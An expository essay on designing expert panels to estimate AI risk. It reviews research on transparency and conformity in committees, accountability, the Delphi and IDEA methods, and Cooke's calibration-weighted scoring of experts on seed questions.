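Advisers are also less likely to conform if they expect later events to show whether they were wrong. For this reason, Prat argues that governments should not reveal advice before people can see the consequences. Sweden, for example, releases internal recommendations only after implementing a decision. A forecast about AI catastrophe over the next decade may take ten years to check, so an expert who gives one in public risks little by repeating what competent people are expected to say.

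### An experiment with red and blue jars

Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, tested a related theory on 132 students in Zurich. In each round, a coin toss selected a red or a blue jar, and two students had to decide which it was. Each student had a 25% chance of being well informed, which meant getting a ball certain to match the jar's colour. The others got a random ball from the jar, which matched 55% of the time because 11 of the 20 balls were the jar's colour.

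The pair told each other their colours, chatted for 90 seconds and voted. They chose red only if both voted for it. A third student, the observer, then estimated how likely they were to be well informed, and the pair's pay depended entirely on that estimate. Unlike Prat's adviser, the pair knew how good their own evidence was.

| What the observer saw | Claims to be well informed that were false | Wrong when the jar was blue | Wrong when the jar was red | Wrong overall |
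|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group decision only | 0.7% | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Individual votes, but no discussion | 7.8% | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
| Votes and discussion | 51.4% | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

When the observer could follow the discussion, students were much less honest about the quality of their evidence and more likely to stick to their first answers. If a poorly informed student had a blue ball and a partner claimed to know that the jar was red, the student always switched to red when the discussion and votes were secret, but only 47% of the time when both were public. Switching was the sensible choice for the group, but it could show the observer that the student had been unsure.

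Pairs who wouldn't change their minds rarely agreed on red, so they made more mistakes when the jar was red and fewer when it was blue. That shift was large and statistically clear, but the overall difference between 27.0% and 33.3% is less certain because each figure has a standard error of more than 3 percentage points. If an AI company's safety committee had to be unanimous to stop a launch and followed the same pattern, public discussion would lead to fewer unnecessary delays but more missed dangers.

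Keeping the discussion private while publishing the votes worked almost as badly as publishing everything. Under that arrangement, well-informed students lied about their colour 19% of the time, apparently because they looked better if their partners voted wrongly. A risk panel that talks in private but publishes each member's estimate under their name may tempt its members to mislead each other in a similar way.

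The students gained nothing from getting the group decision right, and had no private reason to prefer one colour. *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees* considers members who do have a private bias, and concludes that public votes produce better decisions when the bias is large and secret votes do better otherwise. Competent members know the right answer, so they are less willing to vote for their own interests when others can see their votes. Employees with valuable shares in an AI company may have a large bias, which weakens the case for giving them complete secrecy.

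### The Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts

The jar experiment also didn't test the effect of preparation, because students couldn't improve their evidence by working harder. An accident in record-keeping at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, let economists study both preparation and candour there.

Staff had taped the meetings of the Fed's rate-setting committee since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and they had kept typed transcripts. Members thought that the staff kept nothing once the minutes were done. Most learned of the transcripts in October 1993, while Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members could reasonably assume that future ones would be published too. The Fed made that policy formal in February 1995.

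Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would discourage members from testing half-formed ideas and leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Because the discovery surprised most members, researchers could compare how members spoke when they thought the discussion was private with how they spoke once they expected it to be read.

Meade and Stasavage, in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), examined Fed meetings from 1989 to 1997. Greenspan usually proposed an interest rate and then asked the other members for their views. Using a dataset that recorded whether each member agreed aloud, they found that members were less likely to disagree with him after 1993, even after accounting for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts.

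Votes provided a check because the Fed had published them both before and after 1993. The transcripts gave members no new reason to vote differently, and their voting didn't change. After 1993, members were less likely to argue against a proposal and then vote for it. Like the students with the jars, they may have wanted to avoid a record of changing their minds.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, looked at a wider range of behaviour. They counted words, statements, questions and numbers, and used a program to identify topics from words that tend to occur together. They also separated the discussion of the economy, which members prepare for over several weeks, from the more spontaneous policy discussion that follows, in which members respond to the chair's proposal.

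A comparison of the years before and after 1993 could pick up the effects of other changes, such as the state of the economy or the Fed's new practice of lightly editing the transcripts. Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared newcomers with veterans in the same meetings. Newcomers have less established reputations, so career concerns should affect them more. The last column of the table shows how much more a newcomer's behaviour changed than a colleague's with 20 more years at the Fed. All figures are percentages of the average before the change.

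| Measure | Average change after 1993 | Extra change for newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned in the economic discussion | +53% | +48% |
| Numbers mentioned in the policy discussion | +45% | +78% |
| Statements in the policy discussion | −16% | −34% |
| Questions in the policy discussion | −29% | −52% |
| Predicted chance of not dissenting | No clear change | +3.5% |

Newcomers seem to have prepared more but participated less. They also raised a wider range of topics in the economic discussion, but a narrower range in the policy discussion, where they sounded more like their colleagues. Hansen and colleagues interpret these changes as better preparation and more conformity.

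A check by the researchers makes the increase in newcomers' use of numbers less convincing as evidence of preparation. They repeated their analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, when nothing relevant had happened. The estimate of newcomers' extra use of numbers in the economic discussion was 47.5%, almost the same as the real result, although it was not statistically significant. Other signs of preparation held up better. After 1993, newcomers spent relatively more time on data-related topics, while the same test for 1990 gave an estimate in the opposite direction.

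Hansen and colleagues weighed preparation against conformity by measuring whether other members later took up the topics that newcomers had raised. Newcomers' influence on Greenspan at the next meeting rose by between 1.6% and 12.4% relative to veterans, depending on how similarity was measured. They concluded that the benefits of preparation were at least as large as the losses from conformity. But newcomers could get the chair to talk about a topic without being right about it, and the researchers acknowledge that their result doesn't show that interest-rate decisions improved.

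The two studies can both be right, because a member can arrive with more data and still be less willing to contradict the chair. Meade and Stasavage measured open disagreement across the whole committee, while Hansen and colleagues mainly measured how newcomers' speech changed relative to veterans'. Their findings on dissent are in some tension. Hansen and colleagues predicted dissent from the topics members discussed and found no clear average change after 1993. When they applied their comparison of newcomers and veterans to Meade and Stasavage's original measure, newcomers seemed to dissent less, but the result was not statistically significant.

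In terms of the earlier model of a risk estimate, publicity may have increased the strategic shift while reducing honest error. A closed meeting could do the reverse. An AI company employee might say what they believe but have less reason to check beforehand whether it is true.

### Delayed release and meetings before the meeting

Members changed how they spoke despite the five-year delay. That makes sense if they were worried about their careers, which last much longer than five years. A similar delay would probably protect an AI company's technical secrets quite well, since a five-year-old model would have little commercial value. It would give less protection to an employee who expected to stay in the industry for decades.

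People who are uncomfortable speaking on the record may have the real discussion somewhere else. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) argues that publishing transcripts encourages experts to settle their differences over lunch or in a colleague's office, then present a united front in the formal meeting. If everyone takes part in the informal discussion, the result is much the same as in a closed meeting. If some members are absent, the others may settle the matter without hearing their evidence.

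Laurence Meyer, a former Fed governor, recalled that the chair used to visit governors individually in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. But Hansen and colleagues found stronger effects when they left out the other governors and looked mainly at the regional presidents, who worked in other cities. Private talks in Washington are therefore unlikely to explain their results.

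Swank and colleagues also identify a danger in closed meetings. Suppose three experts are initially sceptical of a proposal and should approve it only if all three find good evidence for it. Outsiders see only the decision. Approval makes the experts look competent because it suggests that all three independently reached the same view, while rejection might mean they disagreed. If the experts care enough about their reputations, they may sometimes approve the proposal when only two have found good evidence. Secrecy would then have made them franker with each other but distorted the decision they announced.

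The Bank of England compromises between open and closed meetings. Members of its rate-setting committee debate freely on one day and read out prepared explanations of their positions on another. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the prepared statements after eight years, but not of the free debate. Hansen and colleagues favour this arrangement because members have reason to prepare carefully for the published part and can still try out ideas in the unpublished part. An AI risk panel could similarly discuss evidence in private and then have each member write a full explanation for later release. However, the jar experiment suggests that even a delayed record of individual positions could make some members less open in the private discussion.

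### When having to justify oneself helps

How well experts judge may depend as much on who will ask them to explain their views, and when they learn they will be asked, as on whether the public can listen. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed psychological research on people who expected to have to justify their judgements. They found that accountability does not improve thinking in general, but is most likely to help when people learn about it before forming an opinion and when the audience is well informed, wants an accurate answer and has a legitimate reason to ask.

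It also helps if people don't know what the audience thinks. They then have to consider objections from several directions, whereas people who know the audience's views can most easily avoid criticism by agreeing. A panel of AI company employees would therefore do better to explain its estimates to a reviewer with no known position than to a chief executive or a campaign group whose views are easy to guess.

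Early notice matters because people tend to defend positions they have already taken. In an experiment Tetlock published in 1983, participants read evidence from a murder case. Those who didn't expect to justify their judgements gave too much weight to the evidence they saw first. Telling participants beforehand that they would have to justify their judgements removed this bias, but telling them after they had read the evidence did not.

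Lerner and Tetlock also distinguish accountability for process, where people explain how they reached a judgement, from accountability for outcomes, where people are judged only on the result. People accountable for process tend to weigh the evidence more evenly, while those accountable for outcomes can stick with a failing plan in the hope of being proved right. Accountability for outcomes also works poorly for rare disasters. If one expert puts the chance of an accident next year at 0.1% and another puts it at 5%, there will probably be no accident, and their employer will learn very little about who judged better.

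Even with a good audience, people who expect to explain themselves may give irrelevant details too much weight because they want to show that they considered everything. This could be a particular problem for a panel that receives hundreds of pages of test results from a company.

### Private deliberation with public checks

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the federal government, combine private discussion with several public checks. Under a 1997 amendment to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, they publish the names and short biographies of proposed committee members and invite comments. They may not appoint someone with a relevant conflict of interest unless they consider the conflict unavoidable and disclose it publicly.

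The Academies' committees generally gather evidence in open meetings but can deliberate in private. After a closed meeting, the Academies publish a brief summary that lists the members present and the topics discussed, without attributing opinions to anyone. Outside experts then review the draft report, and the committee doesn't learn who they are until the Academies publish their names with the final report. Members therefore know from the start that experts they can't identify will examine their reasoning, which is close to the kind of accountability Lerner and Tetlock found most useful.

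These rules are almost the reverse of the Chatham House Rule, since they reveal who attended but keep most of the discussion private. Readers can judge whether a committee is balanced, but an AI company would also know which of its employees had joined. The conflict rule would also cause difficulty, because many of the people who know most about frontier models own shares in the companies that build them. The Academies would have to exclude these people or explain publicly why they were indispensable.

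## Does the Delphi method make expert estimates more accurate?

The Delphi method replaces a meeting with a series of questionnaires. Experts send in estimates, read an anonymized summary of the group's answers, and then estimate again.

Researchers at RAND, a research organisation that did much of its work for the US Air Force, began developing the Delphi method in the late 1940s. Dalkey and Helmer, in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, described its purpose as getting the most reliable consensus from a group of experts. Companies and public agencies quickly adopted it in the 1960s to forecast new technology and plan policy. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) guessed that well over a hundred studies had recently been finished, were under way or were being planned. He also reported a series of experiments on whether the method worked.

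### A Delphi exercise with five experts

Suppose an organiser asks five experts how many serious security incidents the leading AI companies will report next year. They answer twice:

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 4 | 9 |
| Expert B | 8 | 12 |
| Expert C | 10 | 10 |
| Expert D | 20 | 18 |
| Expert E | 60 | 25 |
| **Lower quartile** | 8 | 10 |
| **Median** | 10 | 12 |
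| **Upper quartile** | 20 | 18 |

The median is the middle estimate when the organiser sorts all the estimates from lowest to highest, and the two quartiles mark the ends of the middle half.

Panellists are anonymous to one another, which keeps a forceful or senior member from swaying the rest. Dalkey noted that how much people talk in a group has very little to do with how much they know.

Iteration means asking the experts again, which lets them revise an estimate without admitting in front of colleagues that they were wrong. Controlled feedback means the organiser decides what the panel learns between rounds. For example, the experts might read only that the median was 10 and that the middle half of the answers ran from 8 to 20. A summary like this spares them the digressions of a meeting. Statistical aggregation means the group's answer is the median of the final round, so the panel can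 finish without anyone having to give in.

The panel's answer rose from 10 to 12 because B's estimate moved from below the old median to above it. If all five experts had moved to 10, they would have agreed completely without changing the panel's answer. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates shrank from 56 to 16, but more agreement doesn't have to mean more accuracy. If the companies went on to report 14 incidents, the second round cut the panel's error from 4 to 2. If they reported 9, it raised the error from 1 to 3.

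### The RAND experiments

In 1968 Dalkey's team paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to estimate figures from almanacs, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. The students didn't know the answers but could make an informed guess, and the researchers could check how close they came. Answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000.

One experiment compared Delphi with discussion. Ten graduate students formed two groups of five, and each group answered ten questions by questionnaire and ten in face-to-face meetings. The meetings were fairly orderly, with each group picking a leader at random, listing what its members knew, working out the answer in several ways and trying to agree. The questionnaire answers were more accurate on 13 of the 20 questions and the face-to-face answers on 7. If the methods were equally good, chance would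 produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time, and Dalkey accepted that the result was not statistically significant on its own.

In a second experiment, 23 people estimated alone, saw the group's medians and quartiles, and estimated again. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and estimated a third time. The feedback made the median more accurate on eight questions and less accurate on four, while the discussion made it more accurate on nine and less accurate on eight. The panel would have done slightly better to stop before the discussion. But the discussion always came last, when feedback might already have corrected the easiest mistakes, so the comparison wasn't entirely fair.

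Dalkey also cited a study by Campbell in which graduate students, some with business experience, forecast 16 economic indicators. Delphi forecasts were more accurate on 13 of them than forecasts by students who could talk freely and use any method they liked, and less accurate on two. Campbell then had the groups meet to discuss some of the indicators. The two Delphi groups made most of their forecasts worse, while the other two groups improved most of theirs.

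That is the most impressive of the early results, but economic indicators tend to move together, so the 13 wins amount to fewer than 13 independent tests. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, also objected that nobody had shown that the Delphi forecasts differed much from a simple extension of recent trends. He too worked at RAND, and he became one of the method's harshest critics.

Across the RAND groups that Dalkey pooled, the median became more accurate after feedback on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80. None of the 11 groups had more losses than gains. But the typical improvement was small, and the students' answers converged much more than they improved. For a given amount of disagreement, the group's error was larger in the second round than in the first, so anyone who judged the panel's reliability by its final level of agreement would have overestimated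 it.

First-round disagreement is more informative because the panellists haven't yet influenced one another. In *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, Dalkey and Brown (1971) found that the spread of answers was a better guide to accuracy for short-range predictions than for almanac questions. Dalkey also found that groups made smaller errors on questions where their members rated their own competence higher on average, but he couldn't use these ratings to pick out a more accurate subgroup. Letting the most self-assured panellists decide the answer would therefore not have improved accuracy.

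### Later comparisons

Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed the existing experiments in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*. Delphi groups were more accurate than simple averages of individual estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two.

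The first tally is unlikely to be due to chance, but the second could be, because it includes only six decided contests. Neither tally shows how large the advantage was, and both give a small, careless study the same weight as a good one. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the review, pointed out that there were few validation studies and that they often left out important details of their methods. Rowe and Wright also found no consistent evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other structured group methods.

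Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, excluded two of the eight studies comparing Delphi with discussion groups because they hadn't measured accuracy on numerical questions. Of the remaining six, Delphi was more accurate in three, less accurate in one and tied in two. They then ran an experiment with 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania, in 44 groups, most with four to six members. Each group answered ten factual questions by estimating a percentage, such as the share of American adults who had completed four years of college by 2006.

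| Method | What the group did | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Gave two rounds of anonymous estimates, with comments | 5.62 |
| Nominal group | Estimated alone, talked, then estimated alone again | 5.92 |
| Prediction market | Traded contracts whose value depended on the right answer | 7.07 |
| Ordinary meeting | Talked and agreed on an answer | 7.21 |

The overall differences between the four methods were not statistically significant. Delphi's average error was 22% smaller than that of ordinary meetings, which would be a useful improvement, but 11 groups per method are too few to show whether it is real. Delphi was significantly more accurate than meetings on two individual questions and significantly less accurate on none. It was also the only method whose results were significantly more accurate overall than the average of its members' first estimates.

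None of the students had a boss present, and Graefe and Armstrong expected meetings to do worse in a real hierarchy. They also thought structured methods would be more useful when participants had different information to contribute. A panel of AI company staff would have both a hierarchy and different information to contribute. But Delphi doesn't always do better on practical tasks. Sackman described a 1970 study by Farquhar in which Delphi groups did much worse than face-to-face groups at estimating the staff needed for software work.

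### Which part of the method helps

Asking people twice doesn't seem to make their estimates more accurate by itself. Dalkey had one group answer the same questions again after 24 hours without seeing anyone else's estimates. Nine medians improved and nine got worse. In a second group, which waited half an hour, four improved and seven got worse. When this second group then received the usual medians and quartiles as feedback, nine answers improved and five got worse. The same feedback didn't help the first group, where six answers improved and six got worse, so the benefit of feedback wasn't reliable.

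Dalkey found that people who kept their first estimates had usually been more accurate, while the others mostly moved towards the median. He thought this explained part of the benefit, because it brought the group's average closer to the estimates of the people who knew more. Some people also moved closer to the right answer than this explanation predicts, as if the feedback had reminded them of something useful, but the median influenced them far more than the right answer did.

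This mechanism works only if the people who hold firm are well informed. On an AI risk panel, an engineer might stick to an estimate because of an unpublished test result or out of loyalty to the company, and the other panellists couldn't tell which from the estimate alone.

Organisers often ask people with extreme estimates to explain them, then circulate the explanations without names. Dalkey compared a group that received reasons as well as numbers with a group that received only numbers, and found no sign that the reasons made the answers more accurate. In his first comparison of questionnaires with face-to-face meetings, the questionnaire groups had also exchanged reasons. Their answers were best in the second round and got worse after that.

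The students had little evidence to exchange, though. Dalkey described this kind of feedback as "piling opinion on opinion" and thought hard information might have a different effect. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, cite more recent research suggesting that panels' judgements improve only when members share their reasoning. But on a panel of insiders, detailed reasons could reveal who gave them.

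Feedback can also mislead a panel. The closest test that Sackman described was a study McGregor published in 1938, before Delphi existed. McGregor asked 246 people to predict the following year's membership of the US Communist Party, and only 7% answered between 150,000 and 200,000. He later showed the same people past membership figures that he had secretly multiplied by five, then asked them again. This time, 76% answered in that range. In another group, which saw the correct figures, 83% predicted between 30,000 and 40,000.

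McGregor's participants thought they were seeing facts, and people may be more sceptical of a summary of other panellists' guesses. Still, the false figures brought participants' predictions much closer together, around a number about five times too high. A Delphi organiser chooses what everyone sees between rounds, and an AI company that supplies a panel with background data has some of the same power.

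A panel can also appear to reach agreement because people leave between rounds. If expert E had dropped out of the imaginary panel after the first round and nobody else had changed their estimate, the highest answer would have fallen from 60 to 20 and the median from 10 to 9. A reader who saw only the final figures might think the panel had reconsidered a high estimate and abandoned it.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial in which drop-out did little harm. The 76 participants had varying knowledge of Australia's Great Barrier Reef, and 18 withdrew after the first round, mostly because they were too busy. Their first estimates had been about as accurate as everyone else's. Including those estimates in the final averages made the results slightly worse, because the people who left hadn't had the chance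 to correct their mistakes. Employees who leave an AI risk panel on a company lawyer's advice might differ much more from those who stay.

### Sackman's case against Delphi

Sackman looked at about 150 Delphi studies and concluded that governments and companies should stop using the method until somebody had validated it properly. Many of his complaints were about the questions panels were asked. One example was when "mass information utilities" would become commonplace. Someone who thought that mass-produced books qualified could say the sixteenth century, while someone who imagined home computer services could say after 2000. He compared such questions to inkblots because people read their own meanings into them.

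He also thought that experts answered too quickly. As a panellist in a study for Bell Canada, he timed himself answering 207 questions in 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds each, and told the organiser that he had no confidence in his answers. He argued that experts who are "accountable to no one" and expected to reply quickly will fall back on stereotypes.

His third complaint was that Delphi manufactures consensus. Panellists see what the majority thinks and feel pressure to conform, and the organiser then presents their agreement as a finding. Reports often show only the middle half of the estimates, which hides the people who disagree most. Sackman mentioned an early Delphi panel on the 1952 US presidential election. After four rounds, its seven members converged on Adlai Stevenson as the winner, but Dwight Eisenhower won. The panel's agreement was a poor guide to the result in that case,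 though one wrong forecast doesn't discredit a method.

Helmer replied that Sackman's attack was abusive and based almost entirely on misconception, and in 1975 the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted an issue to responses. Sackman had written that he hadn't surveyed all the studies that put the method to practical use, so he had suggested, but not proved, that most Delphi results were unreliable.

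Organisers can fix some of the problems he identified. They can define an event precisely enough for everyone to agree later on whether it happened. They can publish every estimate from both rounds, so that readers can see how much panellists disagreed before the feedback. They can also restore some accountability by learning the panellists' names, while keeping them hidden from the other panellists, and asking for written reasons. Lerner and Tetlock's research on accountability suggests that organisers should tell panellists about this before the first round.

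The objection to quick answers is harder to settle. Dalkey tested time limits from 15 seconds to four minutes and found the smallest errors at around 30 seconds, which suggests that longer thought doesn't always help. But he warned against applying the result to more complex estimates. His students could only search their memories, while an AI safety researcher with access to test reports could learn a lot in an afternoon.

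The experiments that Rowe and Wright collected count against Sackman's view that Delphi is basically unreliable, at least for questions with clear answers. They provide little evidence against his complaint about vague, long-range forecasts. A panel that predicts when AI will "escape human control" without defining the phrase would repeat the mistake he described.

### Adding discussion: the IDEA protocol

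The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi that grew out of requests from the Australian government for better judgements about biosecurity, such as the risks from foreign pests and diseases. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe how to run it:

1. Experts investigate the questions and send in private estimates.
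2. The organiser shows them everyone's answers under code names, and a facilitator leads a discussion of why they differ.
3. The experts make a second private estimate.
4. The organiser combines the second estimates mathematically, usually by taking a simple average, though some organisers give more weight to people with better records.

The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence. The facilitator might ask what could make the true figure very high or very low, but doesn't ask anyone to agree. This procedure is close to that of the nominal groups in Graefe and Armstrong's experiment, which did about as well as Delphi. It gives panellists less anonymity from one another, since people who defend an estimate may reveal that it was theirs. But because the second estimate is private, they can still change their minds, or refuse to, without the others knowing.

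IDEA also changes how people express uncertainty about a quantity. Each expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. Asking for the limits first makes people consider extreme possibilities before they settle on a number. Earlier research found that people were less overconfident when they chose their own confidence level than when the organiser set it.

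Because experts choose different levels of confidence, the organiser stretches or shrinks their ranges to a common level, often 80%:

**adjusted lower limit = best guess − (best guess − lowest value) × (80 ÷ stated confidence)**

**adjusted upper limit = best guess + (highest value − best guess) × (80 ÷ stated confidence)**

Suppose an expert expects 10 security incidents, gives a range of 4 to 22, and is 60% confident in it. To convert this to an 80% range, the organiser multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each limit by 80/60, which gives 2 to 26. The expert can change the new range in the second round if it looks wrong. To estimate the probability of a single event, experts give only a lowest, a highest and a best estimate, because people find it confusing to state how confident they are in a probability.

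The guide gives an example from the Great Barrier Reef of how much discussion can improve a group's estimate. Experts estimated how many crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, divers would count on average during a two-minute survey of one reef. All but one answered 0.5 or less, but the remaining answer was so high that it raised the group's average to 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their estimates and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

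In the full reef trial, one participant admitted that their answer of 60 was a mistake and changed it to 0.6, so discussion evidently caught some serious errors. But the median for the group in the guide was already 0.5 or lower in the first round, so an ordinary Delphi would have given a reasonable answer without any discussion. Part of IDEA's apparent success in this example comes from using an average that one bad answer can badly distort.

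Hemming and colleagues had the reef participants answer 14 questions in eight groups, and could later check 13 of the answers. Of the 44 people who changed at least one best guess, 36 became more accurate overall. Six of the eight groups also improved, but only slightly. When a group changed its estimate on a question, the new estimate was better only 52% of the time, hardly different from chance. The groups' 80% ranges became more trustworthy, containing the truth 77% of the time after the discussion, up from 69% before.

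Neither years of experience nor self-rated knowledge predicted who would be accurate. Combining the estimates of all 58 people who finished the trial gave no better results than a typical group of five to nine. Dalkey had found that errors kept falling as groups grew to 29 members, but his students' guesses varied enormously, so averaging could remove more error. For AI risk, a small panel that covers several companies and kinds of work may be more useful than a large one whose members draw on the same information.

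IDEA also had a longer test in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. Over four years, 150 participants answered at least one of 155 questions about world events, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan by a certain date. They worked in groups of about ten and shared links and comments between rounds. Hanea and colleagues scored each forecast by how far its probabilities were from what happened. Most people who changed their forecasts moved in the right direction.

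People who commented more and shared more material had better scores. This may be because discussion helps, or because diligent people both comment more and forecast better. Participants became more confident after the discussion, but those with narrower ranges weren't reliably more accurate.

Neither trial had a control group that gave two estimates without feedback or discussion in between. Both teams acknowledge that simply thinking again might explain some of the gains. Dalkey's experiments make this less likely, since his students didn't improve when they answered twice without feedback. But the forecasters and reef participants had days or weeks in which news or new research could have changed their minds, while Dalkey gave his students no information beyond what they already knew.

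### When panellists have a reason to mislead

Most experiments on Delphi asked students factual questions and gave them no reason to lie. In Graefe and Armstrong's experiment, the most accurate groups earned more money, so participants did best by saying what they believed. The reef participants also knew that the researchers would score them. These studies test whether Delphi reduces honest error, so they provide very little evidence about whether it would get an AI company employee to report a belief that could harm the company.

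Graefe and Armstrong asked students how free they had felt to participate. Delphi scored higher than ordinary meetings but lower than nominal groups, in which people also talked face to face. This is weak evidence that anonymity among panellists makes people more comfortable, but feeling free to take part in a quiz is very different from feeling free to discuss an employer's secrets. Hanea and colleagues say it "remains to be seen" whether their results would hold among people who want status or have information to guard.

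Feedback could also lead honest panellists to shift their estimates towards false ones. Suppose five experts privately expect 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 security incidents. The three with the highest expectations work for AI companies and report 5, 6 and 7 instead, so the first-round median is 7 when it should be 14. The two honest experts see that they are well above the group and lower their answers to 8 and 9. The median is still 7, but the range has narrowed from 5–12 to 5–9, so the panel looks closer to agreement.

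Hiding the experts' names from one another would do nothing to prevent this if the three employees were worried about their shares or their managers. An organiser who knew where everyone worked could compare company staff's first-round estimates with those of outsiders, before feedback brought them closer together. A gap would be worth investigating. It might mean that the staff were holding something back or that they knew something the outsiders didn't.

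## How can the honesty and accuracy of unnamed experts be tested?

An organiser can test the accuracy of unnamed experts by asking them some questions with known answers. Testing their honesty is harder because the organiser can't compare their answers with their beliefs. Colson and Cooke (2018) acknowledge in *Expert Elicitation* that the only way to find out an expert's beliefs is to ask.

### Scoring experts on seed questions

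Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model, a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions. The organiser knows the answers to these questions, or will soon know them, but the experts don't. Cooke and Goossens reviewed 45 panels that had used the method, on subjects from nuclear accidents to volcanoes, in *TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base*.

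For every question, an expert gives three values that they think the true figure has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bands. If the expert judges uncertainty well, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true figures should fall in these bands, from lowest to highest.

The calibration score compares these expected shares (p) with the actual shares (s). With N seed questions, the analyst calculates:

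**D = 2N × the sum over the four bands of s × ln(s ÷ p)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and an empty band adds nothing to D. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. Analysts calculate it from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions:

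| Where the true figure fell | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the lowest value | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Between the lowest and middle values | 4.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Between the middle and highest values | 4.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Above the highest value | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| **D** | | 15.0 | 1.5 |
| **Calibration score** | | 0.002 | 0.68 |

For Expert A, D is 20 × (0.3 ln 6 + 0.2 ln 0.444 + 0.2 ln 0.444 + 0.3 ln 6), or about 15.0. A well-calibrated expert would get a D this high only about twice in a thousand attempts. Expert A was overconfident, since six of the ten true figures fell outside ranges that should have contained nine.

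The score also falls if an expert's estimates are consistently too high or too low. If all ten true figures were above an expert's middle values, and one was also above the expert's highest value, the calibration score would be about 0.003. This could expose someone who consistently underestimates, whether deliberately or not.

Checking estimates against known values can also show that a panel's combined judgement is poor. Cooke and Goossens describe a nuclear safety study in which eight experts estimated how quickly airborne particles settle on surfaces. Thirteen of the 14 true values were above the median of the panel's equal-weight combination. That combination had a calibration score of only 0.001, compared with 0.52 for the best expert.

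An expert could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst sets a common range that covers all the experts' values and the true figure, usually with an extra 10% at each end. In the simplest version, the information score is:

**information = the sum over the four bands of p × ln(p ÷ w)**

where w is the share of the common range that the band takes up. Suppose the common range is 0 to 120. Expert A gives values of 20, 30 and 50, for an information score of 1.02. Expert B gives 10, 35 and 80, for a score of 0.31. The analyst averages each expert's information scores over the seed questions and calculates a weight:

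**weight = calibration score × average information score**

If these information scores were typical of the two experts, A's weight would be about 0.002 and B's about 0.21, so B would have more than 99% of the total weight. A's narrow ranges can't make up for poor calibration, because information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands. The analyst then averages the experts' probability distributions using these weights.

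Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, explains that experts below a minimum calibration score get no weight. The software chooses the minimum that makes the panel's combined estimate score best on the seed questions. Over a long series of questions, experts who want as much weight as possible do best by stating their true beliefs. In 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, a single expert received all the weight. The published estimate of an AI risk panel could therefore depend entirely on the honesty of one unnamed person.

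Seed questions have to come from the experts' own field. Cooke and Goossens cite research showing that people's results on almanac questions don't predict how well they judge matters in their field. Even questions from the right field can fail. In a study of space debris, the seed questions tested year-by-year knowledge that the experts didn't have. The experts assumed that the number of new fragments grew steadily each year, when it actually varied unpredictably.

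Good calibration doesn't prove special knowledge. In one study, traders estimated at the close of each day where the Amsterdam stock exchange would open the next morning. Their calibration was excellent, but they predicted the opening price no better than a historical average did. An AI company employee could similarly score well on calibration by giving sensible ranges, without knowing anything outsiders don't.

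### Testing the weights on new questions

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies from 2006 to early 2015. Combinations using Cooke's weights beat simple averages in 32 of them when scored on the same seed questions used to set the weights. Most methods look good on the data used to tune them, so Colson and Cooke also set the weights using 80% of a study's seed questions and scored the result on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. The weighted combination won in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, there would be about a 0.1% chance of 26 or more wins.

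However, weighted combinations typically scored only 1.4 times as high as simple averages on the new questions, compared with 3.4 times as high on the original ones. They scored higher because their narrower ranges made them about twice as informative, though they were somewhat less well calibrated. That trade-off may be acceptable when planning a budget, but in an estimate of AI risk, narrower ranges could leave out the extreme outcomes that matter most.

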